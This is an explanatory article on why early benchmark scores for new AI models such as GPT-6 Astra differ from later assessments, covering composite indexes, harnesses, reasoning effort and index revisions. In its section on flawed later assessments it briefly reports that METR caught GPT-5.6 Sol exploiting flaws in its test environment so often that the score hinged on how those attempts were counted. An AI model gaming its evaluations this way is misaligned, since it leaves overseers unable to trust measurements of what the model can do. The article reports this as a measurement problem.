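# Why Launch-Week Scores for New AI Models Differ from Later Assessments

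## What a launch-week score is and what it is later compared with

A launch-week score is a test result for an artificial intelligence model that the developer or an outside evaluator publishes within about a week of the model's release. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and software agents that write code or operate a computer. Over the following months, users vote on the model's answers, evaluators test it on questions they have kept secret, and people who have worked with it for a while form opinions of it. These later assessments sometimes rank the model lower among its rivals than the launch-week score did, and sometimes higher.

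Most launch-week scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark become too close together to rank them with any confidence, and evaluators then call the benchmark saturated. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of the same name, lists six models that score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because a single benchmark covers only a few skills, evaluators often merge several into a composite index, a single number that they compute as a weighted average or with a statistical model.

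Six organisations supply much of the outside evidence:

- Artificial Analysis, a company, averages nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs at least four results to enter it.
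- Arena, a website with more than 10 million monthly users, measures which answers people prefer. It has gathered over 82 million votes.
- ARC Prize, a foundation, measures how well models cope with unfamiliar puzzles. In its current test, ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and the goal of small games by playing them.
- METR, a nonprofit research group, measures how long a task a model can manage. The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.
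- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, measures capabilities that bear on national security, such as skill at cyberattack.

The kind of model partly determines what these bodies can test. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, only through its developer's services. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so outsiders can test it without asking permission. But they need somebody to run it properly, so METR has to find a hosting company with stable, correct output before it can begin.

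### The sequence of a launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the assessments arrived in roughly the usual order, starting with OpenAI's own table. It has forty rows of results for Astra, alongside figures for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and, where OpenAI had them, for four models from Anthropic and Google. Eight of the rows are labelled "internal", which means that outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Astra did not lead in every row. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it scored 57.2%, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

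Each row also depends on how the tester ran the model. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers, and OpenAI reported the best score at any effort. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits on steps. Both can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's table, in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for carrying reasoning forward.

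Results from the outside index followed within hours. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists the company's first Astra results under 3 September. OpenAI's announcement already quoted the index, so the testing must have happened before the release.

First impressions appear at the same time, often from people who have not used the model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed OpenAI's figures on launch day without having had access to the model. Soon afterwards, Willison used Astra to turn a picture of a Fabergé egg into a three-dimensional model, which took just under 18 minutes. Developers choose other reviewers to receive early access. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* introduced a round-up of opinions by saying that "the worst day to evaluate new models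 is the day they come out". The reviewers' differing opinions supported this remark. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto generally preferred Sol to Claude Fable, while Katie Parrott of the media company Every enjoyed collaborating with Sol but still used Fable for jobs she wanted to hand off completely.

The next scores come from preference arenas, where users compare two answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The arena turns these votes into ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Astra joined the ranking for building web pages on 5 September, for general text on 11 September and for web search only on 13 October. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, had no text rating until 31 July. The earliest arena ratings can therefore appear in launch week and count as launch-week scores, although they are based on the fewest votes.

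A private test's questions or answers are unpublished, so developers cannot easily train on them. Some private tests count towards launch-week scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's rule is to report top scores only on its private and semi-private puzzles, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out tests more weight in its index on 4 September "to prevent gaming". Results from slower tests arrive later. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it skips some models altogether. It first adjusts its set-up on a small group of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger group, about 1,000 runs in all. Several reviewers then examine the runs that software or staff have flagged as possible cheating. METR's broader update on capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),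 appeared on 20 November, eleven weeks after Astra's launch.

The last kind of evidence comes from ordinary work, which shows how a model handles jobs that its users understand well and that haven't been cleaned up for a benchmark. The later consensus is the model's standing among arenas, private testers and practitioners once all three have assessed it, usually one to six months after release. Opinion on some models stays divided.

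### The launch gap

The launch gap is the difference between the two standings on a common scale:

launch gap = later standing − launch-week standing

A negative gap means that the model stands lower later than it did at launch, and a positive gap means that it stands higher.

The measures use different units, such as index points, arena ratings and hours of human work, so comparing them requires a common scale. One simple scale is the number of rivals, out of a fixed group, that the model beats. Suppose a new model beats eight of ten rivals on a launch-week index, and three months later beats five of the same ten in an arena. Its launch gap is 5 − 8 = −3. The group has to stay the same because, if the later ranking included two stronger models released in between, the new model would drop in rank even if no one's opinion of its quality had changed. Counting rivals ignores margins, so a narrow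 lead counts as much as a wide one.

### Four possible sources of a gap

A launch-week score may be wrong, or it may be compared wrongly with other scores. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW did the same in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sometimes the tested model is not the one that customers get, as with Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Chance also plays a part. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difference of between one and two of the benchmark's 66 tasks.

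A flawed comparison can still favor the better model. Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* showed that Anthropic had compared its new Claude 3 Opus with year-old results for GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores, but Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly better after using the models. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

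A correctly measured score can still mislead if it reflects contamination or benchmark-specific tuning. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Benchmark-specific tuning is training or model selection that raises scores on known tests more than it raises ability on similar unseen tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that such tuning can inflate its index, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it.

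OpenAI checked for contamination by building a new version of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the original, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On the new version, built from flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop is not a clean measure of contamination, since the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, which strengthened the case that the new model was better.

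Two assessments can disagree because they measure different things, even if nobody made a mistake or tuned anything. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra topped Epoch's index at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part. A programmer could therefore find Fable the better model without contradicting the overall index. Benchmarks differ even more from whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. People can even prefer a model's answers after its test scores fall. Chan cites OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT, in which training a model to follow instructions lowered its benchmark results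 while people liked its answers more.

Finally, the later assessment may be the one that is wrong. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one of its formats favoured whichever answer was on the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. It now corrects for both. In October it changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models' positions changed. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026. METR (2026) faced a harder problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, because it caught the model exploiting flaws in the test environment so often that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

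Rerunning the test at the same settings can reveal an incorrect launch-week score, and testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty can reveal tuning to the original test. If neither check finds a problem, the remaining possible explanations are that the later assessment measures something different or is itself flawed.

### Who relies on launch-week scores

Buyers use these scores to choose a model, so an error means they overpay or get a worse model. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated on 9 September that Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 per index task, while Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score, cost $7.63. A firm with 100,000 such tasks a month would pay $326,000 for Astra and $763,000 for Fable. But a buyer who relied on the launch-day verdict, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, would have seen little reason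 to pick Astra. According to that verdict, Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its higher prices outweighed the savings from using fewer words. Astra matched Fable's score only after Artificial Analysis revised the index.

Forecasters extrapolate from early measurements to predict when AI will reach some milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's time horizon the best benchmark available for this purpose. Forecasters can revise their predictions soon after a model's release. Within two weeks of GPT-5's release in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the LessWrong author ryan_greenblatt (2025), reworked a forecast around a time horizon that had doubled about every 135 days that year.

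The uncertainty in a single early figure can matter a great deal. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged in March that a January forecast was much too conservative, after METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the figure doubles every 135 days, the low end is about five months of progress below the central estimate and the high end about eleven months above it, so a forecaster who takes 12 hours at face value could misdate a milestone by that much.

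Governments track capability to decide how tightly to control a model and to judge how far foreign developers lag behind. By July 2026, according to Platformer, the main question about a new model had become whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Officials may clear a model whose skill at cyberattack they would have wanted to restrict if its score is too low, or keep a useful tool from the people who defend networks if its score is too high. Estimates of foreign progress also depend on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) overhauled its index on 27 October and put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an official who used the index to judge China's distance from the frontier would have seen that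 distance quadruple because the tests changed.

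## How a composite index is calculated, and how revisions moved GPT-6 Astra

Building a composite index means choosing the tests, how to mark them and how to combine the results. Changing any of these choices can reorder the models, even if the models haven't changed. This happened to GPT-6 Astra in its first week. Artificial Analysis placed it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 September 2026 and in joint first place by 9 September.

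### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, gives its nine tests these weights:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business applications | 657 | 1 | 5% |
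| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way | 70 | 3 | 15% |
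| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions from a cleaned-up Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis turns the results of each test into a score *s* between 0 and 100, multiplies it by the test's weight *w*, and adds up the products:

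index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

For several of the tests, *s* is the percentage of attempts that succeed, but some tests define success more strictly than others. An answer on GDP.pdf has to meet every criterion, so one that meets nine out of ten gets no credit. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective the model completes, but none for the task if the model breaks a safeguard. AA-Omniscience produces two scores: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is high when a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

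AA-Briefcase requires an extra conversion. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines their choices with marks for correctness into an Elo rating. Elo is a scale from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The company then converts the rating to a fraction:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

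When version 5 came out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812. This converts to 0.656, which at a weight of 15% contributes 9.8 index points. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later don't change an older model's total.

A model's score also depends on which models judge its answers. An OpenAI model marks at least part of the work on FrontierCode 2.0, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 45% of the weight. Artificial Analysis uses panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models for AA-Briefcase, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family. In version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests and updated the tasks and marking of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, although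 its answers on the three rejudged tests were no better.

Before version 5, Artificial Analysis estimated the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, after running certain models more than ten times. Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance on the same tasks, but not how much it would change with different tasks of the same kind. Several of the tests are also small. Each of the 40 physics problems, for example, is worth a quarter of an index point.

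This second kind of error has a rough upper limit. If a test's *n* tasks are a random sample of all the tasks it could have contained, the standard error of its score is at most √(0.25/n), or about 8 percentage points for 40 problems. This formula doesn't apply to AA-Briefcase ratings, but weighting and combining the errors of the other eight tests gives a standard error of up to 1.5 index points, and so a 95% interval of up to about ±3. Comparisons between two models are more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 at the launch of version 5, a gap equivalent to four physics problems.

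### How weights can decide a ranking

Suppose model A scores 60 and 40 on two tests, and model B scores 45 and 52. With equal weights, A leads 50 to 48.5. If the evaluator weights the first test at 40% and the second at 60%, B leads 49.2 to 48. B leads whenever the first test's weight is below about 44%. An evaluator could defend either 40% or 50%, so the ranking depends partly on the evaluator's judgement of which test matters more.

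How much a test separates models in the index depends on both its weight and how much their scores on it differ. If every leading model scores about 95% on a test, it adds nearly the same amount to each total, however large its weight. A lightly weighted test can have more influence if the scores on it are far apart.

Weights would not affect the ranking if models came in the same order on every test. Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree by calculating the rank correlation for each pair, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch reports a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, though its analysis section swaps the two figures.

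Two tests can have a correlation of this size and still rank different models first. With five models, the correlation is 0.7 if the best model on one test comes third on the other and the rest keep their relative order. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to agree more, since almost any test can separate a 2019 model from a 2025 one. Launch-week comparisons usually involve models released within a few months of each other, so the tests probably agree less. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six models led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored 46 overall, 12 points behind the leader.

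### A fitted scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand. It assumes that each model has a single general ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and it estimates all of them together from the scores. The expected score follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

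On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, one at 170 should score 88% and one at 180 should score 95%. The first ten points of extra ability raise the score by 23 percentage points, but the last ten raise it by only 7. Near the top of the curve, a small error in the score therefore produces a large error in the estimated ability, so a nearly saturated benchmark does little to show which of two strong models is better.

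The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If model A has taken tests 1 to 4 and model B tests 3 to 6, tests 3 and 4 put both on one scale, and other models' results help establish how hard the other tests are. Epoch requires at least four results per model to keep the estimates stable and fair.

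Fitting model abilities and benchmark difficulties together also means that an older model's value can change without anyone testing it again. Suppose an older model did well on a benchmark that seemed fairly easy, and several strong new models then do badly on it. The benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, so the older model's good result now implies more ability than before. The change is usually slight, but someone comparing a model's launch-week value with its current one could mistake it for a change of opinion about the model.

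The numbers on the scale have no meaning by themselves because the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gap corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

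Epoch's method has its own sources of error. Some of the scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish, so Epoch adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch now uses each model's best result across all settings. This makes the index easier to read, but a model tested at many settings has more chances of a lucky result. Epoch also leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, since its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. It therefore couldn't include the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index.

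### GPT-6 Astra's first week

OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis published a much less favorable assessment the same day, which Willison quoted in a blog post. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Claude Fable 5.1, and also below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, Artificial Analysis' page about the model, ranked it eighth among 202 comparable models.

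Astra did better on the company's separate index for coding agents, where it scored 67, two points above Sol. Fable 5.1 led that index with 70, as OODA Loop noted. But the general index shaped some of the early coverage. On 4 September the French trade publication LeMagIT reported that two independent evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, had found no major advance.

The same day, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 4.2. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now four points above Sol, and OpenAI ranked second among developers. Version 4.3 followed within days, with Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. Claude Opus 5 scored 51, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and Sol scored 47.

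All of these totals were lower than before, because the new tests were harder. The four models with a known score on both versions, each at maximum effort, moved as follows:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

Astra's score fell by less than those of the other three models, which dropped by 13 points on average. If Astra had kept its relative position, it would have scored about 48, but it scored five points higher. The fall in its score therefore does not by itself show that the model became worse.

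The revision also produces a launch gap in the number of rivals Astra beat. The fixed group is Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol, and a tie counts as half a win. Astra beat 0.5 rivals on 3 September and 3.5 by 9 September, a gap of +3 before the slower assessments had arrived. All these scores appeared within seven days of the release, so the same evaluator gave Astra at least two quite different launch-week standings.

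Epoch's index put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1, and Lee put Sol four points behind Astra. If the index's old relationship with METR's measure still held, that four-point gap would mean Astra's time horizon was about 1.7 times as long as Sol's. Epoch's ranking was therefore much closer to that of version 4.3 than to that of version 4.1.1. In Epoch's breakdown by subject, Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, while Fable 5.1 remained ahead on software engineering. Astra's position relative to Fable therefore depended heavily on how much of each subject an index included.

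### Where the extra points came from

The percentage weights of the four versions show how much of the index Artificial Analysis changed between June and October. The June weights come from the announcement of version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.1.1 kept those weights and changed only some tasks and judges.

| Test | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (4 September) | 4.3 (September) | 5 (27 October) |
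|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking, conversations with bank customers | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam or HLE-Diamond | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
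| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | – |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| *Share with private questions or answers* | *about 20* | *40* | *45* | *60* |

Most of Astra's six-point lead over Sol on version 4.3 can be traced to particular tests. In the rewritten launch article, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave enough detail to multiply Astra's advantage on several of them by each test's weight in the index. The AA-Briefcase figure assumes that the company already converted Elo ratings the way it does now.

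| Test | Astra's advantage over Sol | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 41 percentage points | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 percentage points | 10% | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo points | 15% | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 8.5 percentage points | 5% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 percentage points | 10% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 percentage points | 10% | 0.4 |

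These add up to 5.9 points, so the contributions from the remaining tests must roughly cancel out. The largest contribution comes from the hallucination rate, which has one of the smallest weights. Sol's rate was 92% and Astra's was 51%, a difference that contributes two index points even at a weight of 5%.

Astra presumably had the same advantage on 3 September. At the older weights, fewer hallucinations and better accuracy would together have been worth about two points. Since the two models finished level, Astra must have lost about as much elsewhere. At least some of this loss came from GDPval-AA, which then had the largest weight in the index and on which Astra rated about 45 Elo points below Sol. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too soon. Using fewer words and steps also made Astra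 cheaper to run.

Version 4.2 halved the weight of GDPval-AA and added two tests on which Astra beat Sol, AA-Briefcase (by about 85 Elo points) and GDP.pdf (by 5 percentage points). Astra's lead over Sol on the index grew by about four points, of which the new tests account for 1.1. The remaining three points, roughly, must have come from different weights for the old tests, the removal of GPQA Diamond and corrections to the marking.

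In version 4.3, the new tests did explain the change. Astra's lead over Sol grew by two points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA contributed 2.3 points to the new lead, so the tests they replaced had hardly separated the two models. The harder Terminal-Bench also helped Astra catch up with Fable 5.1, since Astra scored 59.1% on it and Fable scored 52.0%.

### A planned update or a reaction?

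Artificial Analysis said the revisions brought forward work it had already planned. When it announced version 4.2, it said it had been building parts of version 5 for months and eight months had passed since version 4. It had avoided updates during recent major launches to keep the index stable, but the leading models were now improving so quickly that it felt it had to act. With version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

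There is good evidence that the changes were planned. AA-Briefcase contains multi-week projects with thousands of source files, and the private tasks in AutomationBench-AA required an arrangement with Zapier, the software company behind that benchmark. Neither could be prepared in a few days. GPQA Diamond had become so easy that it no longer separated the leading models, a problem unrelated to Astra. AA-Briefcase, which has the largest weight of the new tests, would also have been an odd choice if Artificial Analysis had wanted to raise Astra's score, because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both did better on it than Astra.

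Some critics in programmers' online discussions thought instead that the company had seen people react with disbelief to the tie between Astra and Sol and had rushed to make the index match their expectations. One considered Astra far better than Sol and the old index plainly bad, but still called it unscientific to adjust the index this way. Another said that evaluators routinely learn from surprising results, but objected that if they re-examine their methods only when a result looks wrong, they will miss errors that produce believable results. This critic proposed that Artificial Analysis commit in advance to a fixed schedule of updates.

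The timing partly supports this criticism. Artificial Analysis had kept the index stable through earlier launches, then changed it the day after this one. It also chose which of the planned changes to bring forward. In version 4.2, the new weights moved Astra more than the new tests did, and they took far less time to prepare than a benchmark. This doesn't prove that Astra's score prompted the update. The company had a plausible reason to update in September regardless of the score, and it may well have had both motives.

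Whichever motive was stronger, the later ranking is probably closer to the truth, since Epoch reached a similar one by a different method. The motive matters more when comparing the index with users' opinions. If Artificial Analysis revised its index because users found the first result implausible, those users' agreement with the revised index isn't independent evidence that both are right. Of the three scores, only the one from 3 September certainly predates the public reaction.

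### What to record on launch day

That score is now hard to find at its source. Artificial Analysis rewrote its launch article, which is now dated 9 September and opens with the tie between Astra and Fable 5.1. The original assessment can still be found in Willison's quotation, in OODA Loop's copy of the opening, and in a two-sentence summary beneath the announcement of version 4.2. Astra's coding index score also changed, from 67 to 62, and it is now tied with Fable 5.1 instead of three points behind. A researcher who collected launch scores from the company's article today would find that Astra had started in joint first place.

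Smaller changes happen without a new launch article. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5 came out and 59 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). The company regraded all models on the physics test in November, which may explain the extra point. It has since updated its list of evaluations to version 5.0.2.

Anyone who plans to compare a launch-week score with a later assessment should therefore save these details on the day:

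- the score, and whether the evaluator measured or estimated it;
- the full version number of the index, including any patch such as 4.1.1;
- the model's settings, especially its reasoning effort;
- the date of the score;
- the scores of the main rivals on the same version;
- a copy of the page.

The effort setting can affect a model's score as much as the index version does. On version 5, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 57 at maximum effort and 55 at the level below, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum. When the whole scale moves, as it did between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, readers can still work out a model's relative position by comparing its score with its rivals' scores.

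Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, records the date of score collection and keeps results from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. If a model has no version 5.0 score, that field reads "N/A", even when an older score exists. Of the gallery's 110 models, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November, but only 15 had a total on version 5.0. Filling the gaps with older scores would have made the ranking look complete, but it would have mixed scores from different tests.

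## Checking who ran the tests and under what settings

Two evaluators can run the same benchmark on the same model and get scores more than 30 points apart. To interpret a launch-week score, a reader can check who ran the test, which version of the model they used, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the company that hosted the model. It also helps to know which results the developer left out. Much of this information is in footnotes, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 17 of them.

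### Who ran the test

A developer's scores for its own model are sometimes too high, as one would expect given that the developer knows how to get the best out of the model and has a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI blamed differences in settings but couldn't tell which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. In a later analysis, however, Epoch AI found that developers' scores on this benchmark matched those from independent runs.

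The differences for Astra were smaller and didn't always favour OpenAI. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by about two points in OpenAI's figures and by seven in Artificial Analysis' own September runs. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra and Artificial Analysis later measured 63%.

Developers also test their rivals' models. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and used one of its own models to judge the answers. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5. One row of a comparison can contain figures from several testers, so a reader needs to check who tested each model.

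### Which version of the model

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench came from a version without its production safeguards. The version OpenAI launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so it would probably complete very few of the same tasks for an ordinary customer. OpenAI had good reason to test this way, because it wanted to know how dangerous the model could be, but the score describes a version that most customers can't use. The figures for Anthropic's Fable models on ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro likewise come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

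Other differences between versions matter less. OpenAI tested its models in a research environment or through its programming interface (API). It warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because ChatGPT uses different instructions and tools.

### Which harness

For simple question-and-answer tests, the harness has little effect on current models' scores. Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA Diamond and found that each uses different wording for the instructions. The packages' default temperatures, which control how random a model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that spread.

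The effect is larger when a model works as an agent, because the harness also supplies its tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Epoch reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The format of the harness's requests can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API format and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service.

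A generic harness tends to lower a model's score because it leaves some of the model's features unused, while a harness adjusted for a particular model tends to raise its score. Repeated adjustment can become tuning to the benchmark. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

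Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a model needs to complete each level. ARC Prize compares that number with the median for people who completed the same level, so a model has to learn each game quickly as well as finish it.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI examined the official harness to find out why. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each step, with less and less of its history available. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (called compaction). Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces).

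ARC Prize largely accepted the argument. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that every API customer can use. He conceded that this could make comparisons between developers less equal, but thought it acceptable if developers clearly reported their settings and cost. Sol is therefore a well-documented case of a test set-up making a model look worse than it was.

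The headline's claim was weaker because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% appears to come from the semi-private ones. The public games may be easier, since Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private ones even in the official harness.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it in both kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

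| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
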